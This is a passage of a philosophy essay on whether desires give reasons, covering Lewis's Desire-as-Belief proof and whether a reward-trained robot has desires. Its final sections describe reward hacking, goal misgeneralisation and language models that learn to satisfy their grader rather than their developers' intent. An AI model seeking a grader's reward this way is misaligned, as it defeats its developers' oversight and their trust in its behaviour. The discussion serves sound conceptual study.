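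This makes objectivism consistent with the facts about taste, but it also makes the argument about Ben seem less secure. If an arbitrary liking and a sensation can together make a state worth having, it is unclear why an arbitrary desire and its fulfilment can't do the same. Heathwood thinks an objectivist can say that they do in the case of well-being, which may consist in a person getting what she wants while she still wants it. An objectivist who says this would agree with Sobel that what people will want, for no reason, affects what they have reason to do now. They would still disagree about whether Katie's need gives a reason to someone who will never care about her.

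### What primitivism leaves unexplained

Schroeder wanted a reduction partly because people who are alike in every other way can't differ in their reasons. Philosophers call this the supervenience of the normative on the non-normative. Suppose two hospital wards are identical, atom for atom. If a patient's pain is a reason for the nurse in one ward to give morphine, it must also be a reason for the nurse in the other. A reduction like Schroeder's would explain this, but primitivists say that counting in favour is something further, so it seems it could be present in one ward and absent from the other. *Normative reality*, a dissertation on the view, argues that primitivists can't explain why this is impossible.

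Scanlon replies by dividing the facts about reasons into two kinds. Some are ordinary facts about the ward, such as the fact that morphine would relieve this patient's pain. Others are what he calls pure normative principles, such as the principle that we have reason to relieve pain. He thinks these principles hold necessarily, whatever any particular ward is like. Both wards therefore fall under the same principles, and the nurses' reasons have to match.

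Critics will ask why the principles couldn't have been different. Primitivists can answer that every theory leaves something unexplained, and that necessary truths, such as the truth that seven is prime, are a reasonable place to stop. But we can prove that seven is prime, and we can't prove that pain matters. This problem faces anyone who refuses to reduce reasons to something else, including someone who holds as a basic truth that desires give us reasons, since they also have to explain why that truth couldn't have been different.

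An objectivist could avoid this disadvantage by offering a different reduction, such as the view that having a reason to do something is just being able to gain knowledge by doing it. Heathwood thinks this is coherent but less plausible than a reduction to desires, because a reason seems to pull us towards an action and a desire really does, whereas the mere fact that an action would lead to knowledge does not.

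A second difficulty is how we could know anything about irreducible reasons. We learn that morphine works by watching what it does. But the fact that a drug is worth giving has no further effects to watch for, so it is unclear how our beliefs about reasons could be right except by luck. Scanlon replies that mathematics is in the same position, and nobody concludes that we know no mathematics. According to *The New York Review of Books*, he rejects the assumption that everything real must meet a standard set by natural science. In *Normative realism and ontology*, Scanlon (2020) calls this a domain-based view, on which questions about numbers or reasons belong to different domains from questions about physical objects.

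He relies on reflective equilibrium within the domain of reasons. We begin with the judgements we are most confident of, look for principles that would account for them, and, when a judgement and a principle conflict, revise whichever seems less secure. Parfit's best-known example shows how this might go. A man cares about pain in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday, so he would choose torture next Tuesday over a hangnail on Wednesday. We are more confident that this preference is mistaken than we are of any theory that would justify it, so we look for a principle on which the day of the pain doesn't matter.

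The method describes well how people think about reasons, but it doesn't show that their conclusions are true. The man might apply it just as carefully, starting from his confidence that Tuesdays are different. And unlike mathematicians, moral philosophers don't settle most of their disputes by proof. According to the Harvard Philosophy Department's summary of *Being Realistic About Reasons*, Scanlon claims that statements about reasons can be definitely true or false, but concedes that it isn't clear that all of them are.

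This seems to me a more serious problem than supervenience. On Schroeder's theory, we could in principle find out what reasons people have by studying what they want and what their actions would bring about. But we would first have to know that the theory was correct, and its defenders argue for it by asking what we think about Ronnie, Lucille and the iron in a car. They therefore rely on judgements about reasons as much as Scanlon does, although they can hope to explain afterwards why those judgements are reliable.

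### Some reasons from each source

Ruth Chang thinks that desires explain some reasons, while philosophers on both sides usually assume that they explain all or none. In *Can Desires Provide Reasons for Action?*, she notes that three leading objectivists each allow an exception. Joseph Raz says that if a pear and a banana would do equally well and you want the banana, it would be irrational to take the pear. Scanlon makes an exception for whims, such as taking one route to his office rather than another because he feels like it. Parfit thinks that people have no reason to like or dislike the touch of velvet, but Chang argues that someone who likes it has a reason to go on touching it. When she put this case to Parfit, he agreed that he might have to qualify his claim that no desire gives a reason. All three regard such cases as peculiar or marginal.

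Chang thinks that in each of the exceptions the person feels attracted to something, and that this attraction need not involve any belief that there is a reason to have it. Her main example is a version of Buridan's ass, the donkey in a philosophical puzzle that stands between two identical bales of hay. Suppose it feels like eating the bale on the left. We would need no further explanation if it went left, but we would be puzzled if it went right. The left bale's taste can't give it a reason to go left, since the bales are the same. It might enjoy the left one more, but only because it feels like eating that one.

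An objectivist might treat the feeling as a way of breaking ties, with no more weight than a coin toss. Chang replies that feeling like Chinese food gives you some reason to have it, even if an Italian restaurant is somewhat better in every other way. This is a better test than Archer's falling branch, where nothing counted against acting on the desire, because no one would say that a coin toss gives you a reason to choose the worse restaurant. Chang also argues that someone with stronger reasons of other kinds to become a doctor might still have most reason overall to become a philosopher, because philosophy attracts her.

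If Chang is right, Dancy and Parfit are wrong to say that desires never add anything. Someone who holds the hybrid view can take reasons of taste at face value, without a theory of pleasure, and still think that the smoker has a reason to stop and that everyone has a reason to help Katie. They can also agree with Quinn about Radio Man, since Chang counts an urge like his as a mere impulse, not an attraction.

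The feeling of attraction may not be what matters. Shaw (2021), in *Do affective desires provide reasons for action?*, doubts that the way these desires feel explains their importance, and suggests looking instead at what the feelings do for us. Others may worry that a view with two sources of reasons is untidy. Chang replies that both kinds of reason come from features of the action. For example, when a woman terrified of cockroaches runs from one, running takes her away from a harmless insect, which gives her no reason to run, but it also calms her fear, which does.

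Anyone who accepts the hybrid view has to say when an attraction counts. Chang thinks that what you feel like doing is irrelevant when you can save either one drowning stranger or two, but relevant when you choose a restaurant. The strength of the attraction can't explain this difference, and Chang doesn't suggest that a further desire does. The difference seems to be a fact about reasons that holds whatever anyone wants. People who accept the hybrid view therefore still need either an objectivist account of such facts or the primitivist's claim that they have no explanation.

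## Can decision theory let desires follow beliefs about what is good?

An objectivist expects a rational person's desires to follow her beliefs about what is good, or about what she has reason to want. David Lewis argued that even a perfectly rational person's desires can't always match these beliefs. His argument uses decision theory, which represents beliefs and desires with numbers and describes how they should combine.

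Lewis's *Desire as belief* (1999), first published in 1988, opens with a department that must hire either Meane or Neiss. Neiss is your old friend, affable and fair-minded, while Meane is quite the opposite but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that hiring Meane would be good, all things considered. An opponent of the Humean theory of motivation says that this belief moved you against all your desires. Lewis replies that some desires are warm, like your desire to have Neiss as a colleague, and others are cold, like your desire to hire the best candidate, and that a cold desire can move you without any enthusiasm.

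A subtler opponent could accept that you had the cold desire but argue that a rational person who believes something is good must want it to a matching degree. Lewis stated this idea as the Desire-as-Belief thesis and tried to refute it.

### Credence and desirability

A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 for what you are sure is false to 1 for what you are sure is true. When you learn something, you should discard the possibilities it rules out and scale up your credences in the rest in proportion. This is called conditioning. For example, before you see how a fair die has landed, your credence in a six is 1/6. If you learn that the number is even, three equally likely possibilities remain, so your credence in a six rises to 1/3. C(six | even) is your credence in a six given an even number, whether or not you have learned that the number is even.

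Lewis measured desire with a theory of Richard Jeffrey's. The desirability of a proposition A, written V(A), is the average value of the different ways A could be true, weighted by how likely each of them is given A:

V(A) = V(A and S₁) × C(S₁ | A) + V(A and S₂) × C(S₂ | A) + …

Here S₁, S₂ and so on are possibilities, exactly one of which is true. Suppose the party is worth 10 to Ronnie if the band turns up and 2 if it doesn't, and he thinks the band has a 75 per cent chance of turning up if he goes. The desirability of his going is then 10 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.25 = 8.

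### Lewis's contradiction

To keep things simple, Lewis assumed that a thing is either good or not good, and he measured desirability on a scale from 0 to 1. On the Desire-as-Belief thesis, a rational person satisfies this equation for every proposition A, whatever she has learned so far:

V(A) = C(A is good)

Lewis also assumed Invariance, the principle that learning that A is true doesn't change A's desirability. This may sound wrong, because people often stop longing for what they have. But Ronnie's calculation already considered only evenings on which he goes to the party. Learning that he will go leaves the chance of the band at 75 per cent, so the average is still 8. Robert Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, derives Invariance from Jeffrey's formula in this way, on the assumption that the values of fully specified possibilities stay fixed. (He is not the Bernard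 Williams who wrote about internal reasons.)

The thesis and Invariance together have a surprising consequence:

1. By the thesis, A's desirability now equals your present credence that A is good.
2. By the thesis again, if you learned A, its desirability would equal your credence that A is good given A.
3. By Invariance, A's desirability is the same before and after you learn A.
4. So C(A is good | A) = C(A is good).

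Step 4 means that A and "A is good" are independent, so learning A never changes how confident you are that A is good. Since the thesis should hold whatever you have learned, the two must stay independent however learning changes your credences.

Suppose you missed the department's meeting. You have credence 0.5 that Neiss got the job and credence 0.5 that this would be a good result, and you treat the two propositions as independent. A colleague who knows whether each is true tells you only that at least one of them is.

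| Possibility | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| Neiss got the job, and that is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Neiss got the job, and that is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Neiss didn't get the job, but it would have been good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Neiss didn't get the job, and it would not have been good | 1/4 | 0 |

Your credence that it is good for Neiss to get the job is now 2/3. But if Neiss gets it, only the first two possibilities remain, and the result is good in just one of them, so your credence that it is good, given that Neiss gets the job, is still 1/2. The two propositions are therefore no longer independent. According to the thesis, you should want Neiss to have the job to degree 2/3 now and to degree 1/2 once you hear that Neiss has it, which contradicts Invariance.

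Hájek and Pettit (2004) point out in *Desire Beyond Belief* that requiring only a rough match between desire and belief doesn't help, because the gap can be large. If you had given Neiss only a 1 per cent chance, the same message would have raised your credence that the appointment would be good from 0.5 to about 0.99, while your credence given the appointment would have stayed at 0.5. A gap can also open when both credences fall. In the original case, if your colleague had said that the two propositions were not both true, your credence that the appointment would be good would have fallen to 1/3, and your credence given the appointment to 0.

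Lewis concluded that we should give up the thesis rather than the rule for learning from evidence. People can keep the thesis only if they are already certain of so much that such messages make no difference.

The example also suggests why the thesis fails. Your colleague's message ruled out only a case in which Neiss didn't get the job. Jeffrey's formula for the desirability of the appointment doesn't include such cases, so the desirability stays at 1/2. But your credence that the appointment would be good depends on every case, including those in which someone else got the job.

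### Did anyone hold the thesis?

Many critics accept Lewis's proof but deny that it matters much. Ruth Weintraub and Steven Daskal, for instance, object that no sensible opponent of Hume held the thesis that Lewis refuted. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, replies that this may help anti-Humeans about motivation but doesn't protect others from the argument. He quotes Graham Oddie, who called it "a massive problem for realism about value". Oddie was concerned because even someone who thinks beliefs never move us by themselves may hope that an ideal person would want things just as much as she believes them good.

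Weintraub and Daskal are right about the simple thesis, because it wrongly equates being sure that something is good with thinking it very good. Bradley and Stefánsson (2016) show this in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance* with an example that doesn't rely on Invariance. Two friends, Ann and Bob, fall overboard while sailing with you and are about to drown. You are almost certain that saving Ann would be good, so by the thesis the desirability of saving her is close to 1. Saving both friends seems about twice as desirable as saving one, so the thesis would require a credence of nearly 2 that saving both is good, but credences can't exceed 1.

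A defender could try to make the numbers fit in two ways, but both have implausible results. If you were 90 per cent sure that it would be good to save Ann and 95 per cent sure that it would be good to save both her and Bob, the thesis would hold. But saving Bob as well would then add very little, and nobody who had pulled Ann out would think it added so little. Alternatively, your credence that it would be good to save Ann might be below one half. With six friends in the water, though, it would have to be no higher than one in six.

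Allowing degrees of goodness solves this problem but doesn't by itself answer Lewis. He considered a version of the thesis on which you want something as much as you expect it to be good. If you think saving Ann is equally likely to be good to degree 4 or to degree 6, you should want it to degree 5. Lewis derived a similar contradiction from this version, again using Invariance.

### Expected goodness, given that it happens

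Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposed a thesis that avoids Lewis's contradiction. He thinks we should want something to the degree that we expect the world to be good if it happens. To calculate this, we divide the possibilities according to how good the whole world would be, and weight each degree of goodness by how likely it is given A:

V(A) = 1 × C(the world is good to degree 1 | A) + 2 × C(the world is good to degree 2 | A) + …

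In the simplest case, goodness has only two levels, 1 and 0. Suppose that if Neiss gets the job, the world is good to degree 1 if the appointment is good and to degree 0 if it isn't. The expected goodness given the appointment is 1/2 both before and after your colleague's message, as Jeffrey's formula requires. Bradley and Stefánsson show that Broome's equation follows from that formula once we group the possibilities by how good they are.

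Broome thinks that Humeans and their opponents can both accept his thesis, because their disagreement is about what makes a world good. For a Humean, people's desires ultimately determine how good a world is. The thesis therefore doesn't show whether reasons come from desires, but it allows an objectivist to say that rational desires follow beliefs about what is good.

Broome's thesis no longer matches a desire with a belief about the thing desired. Robert Williams points out that we might want to know how believing that it is good to give to charity can motivate someone to give, but the thesis mentions only beliefs about how good whole worlds are. We can't fix this by finding a proposition, "giving is good to degree 5", whose credence always equals the conditional credence that the world is good to degree 5, given that one gives. Lewis proved in the 1970s that, except in trivial cases, no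 fixed proposition can have a credence that always equals a given conditional credence.

Campbell tries to avoid Lewis's contradiction by arguing that if the Desire-as-Belief thesis is true, "A is good" must be a disguised conditional, roughly "if A, then something good happens". An agent's credence in it would then always equal their credence that something good happens given A, and the table about Neiss would be wrong to treat the appointment and its goodness as logically separate. But this requires the kind of proposition that Lewis's earlier proof about conditionals rules out. Campbell replies that this would be a new argument against the thesis, and that philosophers dispute the earlier proof. His reply makes the thesis depend on that dispute, so it would not reassure anyone who accepts the proof.

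Huw Price had suggested a simpler change, in which how strongly someone desires A matches their credence that A is good, given A. According to Campbell, Lewis answered that this amounts to the view that people want things to the degree that they expect something objectively good to happen. Rational people with the same beliefs would then all want the same things. Lewis thought this was a form of anti-Humeanism but "not the right form", and he didn't try to refute it, though many objectivists would be happy with it.

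A later result may also cause trouble for Broome's thesis. Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, proves that the thesis and three further conditions, which he considers reasonable, can all be true only in trivial cases. Someone who accepts the thesis therefore has to reject at least one of those conditions. Rejecting a condition seems easier than giving up the thesis, since the thesis follows from Jeffrey's formula.

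### Wanting what you already have

Bradley and Stefánsson reject Invariance and think Jeffrey's theory, which Lewis used, is inconsistent with it. Jeffrey usually interpreted desirability as how welcome a piece of news would be. It is no news that something either will or won't happen, so he gave every such certainty a desirability of zero. It follows that anything you consider likely must have a desirability close to zero.

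For example, suppose it is 10 points better to survive the day than to die, and you are 90 per cent sure that you will survive. Surviving must then have a desirability of 1 and dying −9, because 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−9) = 0. If you become 99 per cent sure, the figures change to 0.1 and −9.9. When you are certain that you will survive, the desirability of surviving is 0. This fits Socrates' remark in Plato's *Symposium* that people desire only what they don't have. It also fits how people react to news, since hearing that you will survive is hardly exciting, whereas hearing that you won't would be devastating.

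Without Invariance, step 3 of Lewis's argument fails. Bradley and Stefánsson say that a related proof, *Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference*, also relies on Invariance. But philosophers disagree about what Jeffrey's theory implies. Stefánsson wrote in *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability* that Jeffrey himself assumed Invariance, or something very close to it.

The survival example also shows how Lewis could reply. The gap between living and dying is 10 points throughout, and only the zero point moves. If we keep the zero point fixed, desirability measures how good things would be rather than how welcome the news would be, and Invariance is true again. Bradley and Stefánsson mention this reading but set it aside. So they show that Lewis's proof fails for one familiar notion of desire, but not for the one that seems most relevant to beliefs about goodness. On their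 reading, the Desire-as-Belief thesis would also imply that someone who becomes certain of surviving should become less confident that surviving is good. They respond that her ranking of possible worlds stays the same, and that phrases like "good to degree 5" change their content as the scale shifts.

Lewis also gave a separate argument for Invariance, which is that a fully specified possibility includes the facts about what is good, so we can work out its value from those facts without consulting our own opinions. If someone describes a world in which pain is the only good and everyone is about to suffer forever, we have to say that the suffering would be good in that world, even though we are sure that pain isn't good. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that this argument requires each possibility to specify how good it would be if that same possibility were actual. Someone can believe that rain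 tomorrow would be good without believing in propositions about their own value. This is a good reply to Lewis's argument, but it doesn't affect Robert Williams's simpler derivation from fixed values.

### Separating facts from values

Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, try to keep both the thesis and Invariance by limiting what people can learn. They divide each possible world into a factual part, such as who got the job, and an evaluative part, such as which appointments would be good. They assume that a person's credences about facts are independent of her credences about values. If she learns only facts, her credences about values never change, and Lewis's contradiction doesn't arise. Their restriction would exclude your colleague's message about Neiss because it mixes a fact with a value.

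This shows that the thesis and Invariance are consistent in some nontrivial cases, but the restriction is severe. If you trust the hiring committee, learning that it chose Neiss is evidence that Neiss was a good choice. Bradley and List allow for such correlations but think Invariance is then implausible, since it is no surprise that learning A changes our evaluation of A. They conclude that Lewis's argument is "valid only in cases in which it is unsound".

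But the committee example doesn't clearly count against Invariance. Before you hear the result, you can work out that if the committee chose Neiss, Neiss was probably a good choice. Jeffrey's formula uses this conditional judgement, so the appointment's desirability needn't change when you hear the news. The news does change your unconditional credence that Neiss would be a good choice. This supports Price and Broome, who match desires with conditional credences.

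Robert Williams also suspects that there are some propositions people can't learn. Perhaps nobody can learn purely factual information without changing any of her views about goodness, or learn only that at least one of the two claims about Neiss is true. He would therefore keep conditioning as the rule for learning but deny that every application of it leads to a coherent state of mind. This reply is promising, but its defenders have to say which propositions people can't learn, and why your colleague's message is one of them.

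### Wanting and choosing

Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, suggest that anti-Humeans could instead measure desire with causal decision theory. This theory evaluates an option by what it would cause, not by what choosing it would be evidence for (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causal Decision Theory*).

The difference matters in Newcomb's problem. You can take just a closed box, or both that box and an open one containing £1,000. Someone who is very good at predicting people's choices has put £1 million in the closed box only if she predicted that you would leave the open one. Taking both boxes doesn't affect what is in the closed box, but it is strong evidence that the closed box is empty.

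Suppose you initially think the closed box is equally likely to be full or empty. The causal value of taking both boxes is then 0.5 × £1,001,000 + 0.5 × £1,000 = £501,000. If you learn that you are going to take both, you will be almost certain that the closed box is empty, and the value will fall to little more than £1,000. Invariance is therefore false on the causal measure, and Lewis's proof doesn't apply to it.

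Lewis accepted causal decision theory for choices but not for desires. As Hájek and Pettit explain, he thought that winning a million could be highly desirable even to someone who had no way to bring it about. Byrne and Hájek have to reject this separation. But many people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem would still hope to discover afterwards that they had taken only one, even though it does seem odd to want something, all things considered, and rationally choose against it.

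Robert Williams argues that the contradiction still arises on most formulations of causal decision theory. If someone is certain how everything that matters depends causally on what she does, then on one standard formulation her causal weights equal Jeffrey's conditional credences, so Lewis's proof applies to her. Williams finds one formulation in which the original argument cannot be made, but he objects to it on other grounds. The example of Ann and Bob also refutes the simple causal version of the thesis, since saving both friends still has about twice the value of saving one.

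Byrne and Hájek offer anti-Humeans two other replies to the refutation. Anti-Humeans can say that it concerns only hyper-idealised agents, or they can deny that decision theory can express their view at all. The first reply is weaker than it looks, because an objectivist who wants desires to follow beliefs about the good usually has an ideal agent in mind.

### Goodness that depends on the agent

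Lewis's proof requires "A is good" to express the same proposition before and after you learn something. Hájek and Pettit point out that it might not. If what counts as good depends partly on the state of mind of the person judging, the proposition can change whenever her credences do. Your colleague's message raised your credence in one proposition about Neiss to 2/3, but "A is good" might now express a different proposition, in which your credence is still 1/2.

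Lewis had foreseen this reply and thought it too easy, since for almost any degree of desire we can find some proposition with the same credence. Hájek and Pettit answer that several established ethical theories make goodness or rightness depend on the agent in this way. G. E. Moore, for example, described a view on which calling something good means saying that you approve of it. The drawback is that if you call an appointment good and someone else denies it, you each report your own attitude and don't contradict each other. Hájek and Pettit think the two of you could still have something to discuss if you assume that your minds work alike, because a difference in approval would suggest that one of you has made a mistake.

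An objectivist may prefer a proposal about the word "right". On this proposal, what is good is the same for everyone, and the right option for a person is the one with the greatest expected goodness according to her own credences. Learning something can then change which option is right for her without changing what is good. But credences about what is right seem to fit degrees of desire badly. Someone who knows her own mind will often be certain which option has the greatest expected goodness by her own credences. She will then have credence 1 that this option is right and credence 0 that any worse option is, although she may want the second-best option almost as much as the best.

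### Desires that follow beliefs about reasons

Lewis's proof does not depend on the meaning of "good". If we replace "A is good" with "there is a reason to want A", the same numbers lead to the same contradiction. The proof therefore refutes anyone who accepts Invariance and holds that a rational person wants a thing exactly as much as she is confident that there is a reason to want it.

Scanlon doesn't hold this, since he thinks people can want things that they judge they have no reason to want. He gives no formula for the strength of a desire. Credence that there is a reason would be a poor measure, because people can be certain that there is a reason to eat a biscuit and doubtful that there is a reason to change career. A better measure would be how strong a person expects the reasons for welcoming something to be, given that it happens. This has the same structure as Broome's thesis,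 so Lewis's proof doesn't rule it out. Gregory, who thinks that desires are beliefs about reasons, could also adopt it if he allowed these beliefs to be conditional.

The contradiction is as much a problem for subjectivists as for objectivists. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that a subjectivist can interpret "A is good" as "A would satisfy my considered desires". It seems reasonable that a rational person should want things to the extent that she believes they would satisfy her considered desires, but Lewis's proof applies to that claim too.

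A consistent version of the thesis that desires follow beliefs about what is good would not refute the Humean theory of motivation. As Michael Smith explained, that theory is compatible with rational requirements to want certain things.

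## Does a machine that maximises a score have desires or reasons?

Philosophers devised their theories of desire for people and animals, but we can also apply them to a machine, such as an imaginary robot called the lamp-keeper, which looks after the lamp at a harbour entrance. Its designers train it by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions and receives a numerical reward after each one. It gets 1 point when its camera shows the lamp is lit and nothing when the lamp is dark. It can press the switch, fetch a new bulb from a cupboard, fit the bulb or wait.

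Nobody tells the lamp-keeper which action is correct. It keeps an estimate of how much reward will follow from each action in each situation, and it usually picks the action with the highest estimate. In Q-learning, a method that Butlin explains in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), the system corrects its estimate after each action by some fraction of this error:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

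R is the reward the machine has just received, and Q(s, a) is its old estimate for the action it took. Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the new situation, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose the bulb has burned out, all the estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, the lamp-keeper corrects each estimate by half the error, and each run ends when the lamp comes on. The first time it fits a new bulb, it gets 1 point. The error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, so its estimate for fitting a bulb rises to 0.5. On the next run, fetching a bulb earns no points, but it leads to a situation where fitting one has an estimate of 0.5. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, so the estimate for fetching rises to 0.225. The lamp-keeper learns to fetch bulbs even though fetching one never earns a point.

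### Does the lamp-keeper have a goal?

Having a goal may take less than having a desire. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, adopts a deflationary notion of a goal from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. On this view, a system has a goal if attributing one to it helps us predict, understand or control what it does. A pocket calculator has no goals, because we learn nothing more about it by supposing that it aims at correct answers. But we can sometimes predict a chess program better by supposing that it is trying to capture the queen. The lamp-keeper also has a goal in this sense, because if we suppose that it aims to keep the lamp lit, we can predict that it will replace a dead bulb, or press the switch again after a visitor turns the lamp off.

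Butlin thinks that having a goal also requires a certain kind of history. AlexNet, an image classifier, learned from correctly labelled pictures. Its answers had no effect on which picture came next, so it could never learn to do one thing for the sake of another. For Butlin, AlexNet has the function of classifying images, much as a heart has the function of pumping blood, but it has no goal. Reinforcement learners do have goals, because they learn to act in ways that bring later reward, as the lamp-keeper learns to fetch bulbs. A robot that followed a plan its programmers wrote wouldn't have a goal, because it would have learned nothing.

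Suppose engineers record everything the lamp-keeper does and train a second robot to copy it by showing it the right action for each situation. The copy behaves exactly like the original, so on Dung's notion both have the same goal, but on Butlin's account only the original has one. Butlin's distinction may help to say when a machine has failed by its own standard, but it doesn't help predict what the two robots will do. Butlin also says the account isn't meant to describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, so the lamp-keeper could satisfy the account without wanting anything.

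### Verdicts from the theories of desire

If wanting something is only being disposed to bring it about, the lamp-keeper wants the lamp to be lit. But many philosophers prefer a more demanding version, also described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), on which wanting something is being disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. A lamp-keeper that uses Q-learning stores a number for fetching a bulb but no information about what fetching leads to. If the cupboard were empty, it might keep going there until repeated failures lowered the number.

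Other reinforcement learners learn a model that predicts what each action will lead to, and they choose by comparing the predicted results. A lamp-keeper of this kind could give up on the cupboard as soon as it learned that the cupboard was empty. Its predictions do much of what beliefs do, so it has a better claim to having a desire under the demanding version.

On the affective theory that Smithies and Weiss defend, the lamp-keeper has desires only if it can feel attracted or averse to something. A reward of −1 would change its estimates, but that doesn't mean the reward would hurt. Butlin, in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, separates the question of whether a system is conscious from what would make its experiences feel good or bad, and the affective theorist needs to answer both.

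Scanlon's directed-attention theory requires that considerations strike the lamp-keeper as reasons. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that systems that use a model to look ahead can reasonably be said to act for reasons. As Dung reports the argument, these systems represent facts that count in favour of their actions, given their goals, and act on those facts. Dung replies that acting for reasons may also require a system to represent its reasons as reasons, reflect on them, and approve or reject them.

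Scanlon requires less than this, because something can seem to be a reason to a person who never reflects on it. But Dung's reply still identifies what is missing. The lamp-keeper can represent that there are bulbs in the cupboard, which may be a reason to go there, without representing it as a reason. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) goes further than Butlin by attributing a kind of intent even to learners that don't use a model, on the ground that people often act from fast, habitual thinking too. Even if this is right, it doesn't show that these learners meet Scanlon's condition, which is about apparent reasons.

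Timothy Schroeder's reward theory is the most favourable to machines, because it allows a creature that can neither move nor feel to have desires. In *Can machines have desires?*, Tan applies the theory to a learner in which one part chooses actions and another predicts reward. When the prediction is wrong, the second part sends out a correction that resembles the dopamine signal in the brain. Tan concludes that such a machine can plausibly have desires.

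The theory also requires the machine to represent what it wants. If the lamp-keeper works out its own reward from a camera image of the lit lamp, a representation of the lamp drives its learning. If the designers' computer just sends it a number, it is less clear that the lamp-keeper represents the lamp as a reward. If the designers switch off learning after training and leave the lamp-keeper at work, no representation drives its learning, so it may no longer have a desire on this theory. For Butlin, it would still have a goal, because its past learning still explains what it does.

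The lamp-keeper is imaginary, so all the verdicts in this table are inferences from the theories, although Tan reaches the last verdict about a similar learner.

| Theory | What a desire is | Does the lamp-keeper have one? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple dispositional | A disposition to bring something about | Yes |
| Dispositional, with beliefs | A disposition to do what one believes will bring something about | Plausibly, if it uses a model |
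| Affective | A disposition to feel attraction or aversion | Only if it can feel |
| Directed attention | Attention that keeps turning to apparent reasons | Probably not |
| Belief about reasons | A belief that one has a reason | Probably not |
| Reward | A representation that serves as a reward in learning | Plausibly, if it represents the lamp and is still learning |

### Whose reasons are they?

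The lamp-keeper is much like Radio Man, since both adjust what they do to their circumstances and neither gets anything out of the result. One difference is that we know why the lamp-keeper behaves as it does. But suppose a psychologist had given Radio Man his urge by rewarding him with sweets in childhood, and the sweets stopped years ago. This would explain why he turns on radios without making it any more sensible. If Quinn is right that Radio Man has no reason to turn on radios, the lamp-keeper's training doesn't give it a reason to light lamps.

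The designers do have a reason to keep the lamp lit, which is that boats might otherwise hit the rocks. This doesn't become the lamp-keeper's reason just because the designers built the lamp-keeper for that purpose. People make corkscrews because they want to open bottles, but no one thinks a corkscrew has a reason to turn. On a desire-based theory, the danger to boats gives the designers a reason because they want the boats to be safe. The lamp-keeper has no such desire. If the harbour closed, the designers' reason would disappear, but the lamp-keeper would go on changing bulbs.

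An objectivist might say that the danger to boats is a reason to light the lamp, regardless of what anyone wants. If so, and if the lamp-keeper can have reasons at all, it has this one. The reason would come from the danger, so the lamp-keeper would have it no matter why its designers built it.

Under hypotheticalism, the lamp-keeper has reasons if it has desires. If it wants the lamp to be lit, the fact that there are bulbs in the cupboard is a reason for it to go there, because that fact helps explain why going there makes the lamp more likely to be lit. The lamp-keeper doesn't need the concept of a reason to have one, since the theory concerns objective reasons.

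This result could be a problem for Mark Schroeder's account of weight, which depends on reasons that every agent shares. If the lamp-keeper is an agent, any reason it lacks is not shared by every agent. Wanting a lamp to be lit doesn't seem to give it a reason to put weight on Katie's need. So if we count such simple machines as agents, there may be too few shared reasons to make moral reasons weighty for people. Schroeder's best reply is probably to count only the reasons shared by agents who can deliberate about what to do. He would then have to show that any agent who can deliberate has the right reasons.

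The lamp-keeper's reasons also depend on exactly what it wants. If it wants points, and shining a torch into its camera would earn them, it has a reason to do so, but if it wants the lamp to be lit, shining the torch wouldn't help.

### Utility, reward and acquired goal

The utility a designer writes down, the reward a machine receives in training and the goal it ends up pursuing can differ, though people often confuse them. The lamp-keeper's designers might assign a utility of 10 to a night on which the lamp guides boats safely home, 0 to a dark night and −50 to a fire. The training reward is 1 point whenever the camera shows a lit lamp, regardless of whether boats get home or a fire starts. After training, the lamp-keeper might pursue a lit lamp, a bright camera image, points, or something else that happened to accompany these during training.

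A machine can earn a very high reward even when the result is very bad by its designers' utility. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung mentions video-game systems that collected points without playing as their designers intended, such as by moving in circles indefinitely.

The goal a system learns can also differ from what it was rewarded for. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues describe a well-known example in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). Researchers rewarded a system for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level, and it learned to run to the right rather than to seek the coin. Its behaviour in training could not have shown which of the two it had learned.

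*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows how this can happen in a very simple simulated learner. The reward depended only on a hidden quality of each action. The actions also had a trait that didn't affect the reward but was correlated with the quality to varying degrees. Although the reward function never changed, the trait became more common when it went with high quality and less common when it went with low quality. In the same way, a lamp-keeper that had used only yellow bulbs in training might come to pursue yellow light.

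Dung suggests that, on the deflationary notion of a goal, a reinforcement learner's reward function seems to determine its final goal. The coin example counts against this. Once someone moves the coin, we predict the system better by supposing that it aims to reach the right-hand end, so that is its goal on the deflationary notion. Butlin's account seems to imply a different goal, because it ties a system's goal to the reward that shaped its behaviour. A defender of Butlin could say that the system still has the goal of getting reward but is now failing to achieve it.

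Many researchers accept the reward hypothesis, that we can think of every goal as maximising a reward signal. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, count it among the dogmas of their field. But even if designers could write a reward for every possible goal, a machine trained on a reward wouldn't necessarily acquire the corresponding goal.

### Turning a model towards its grader

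Unlike the lamp-keeper, a language model can learn that a grader (an automated process) scores its answers and favours some over others. It might then aim to satisfy the grader rather than do what its developers intended, which Højmark and colleagues call reward-seeking. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeker and a model that follows its developers' intentions behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

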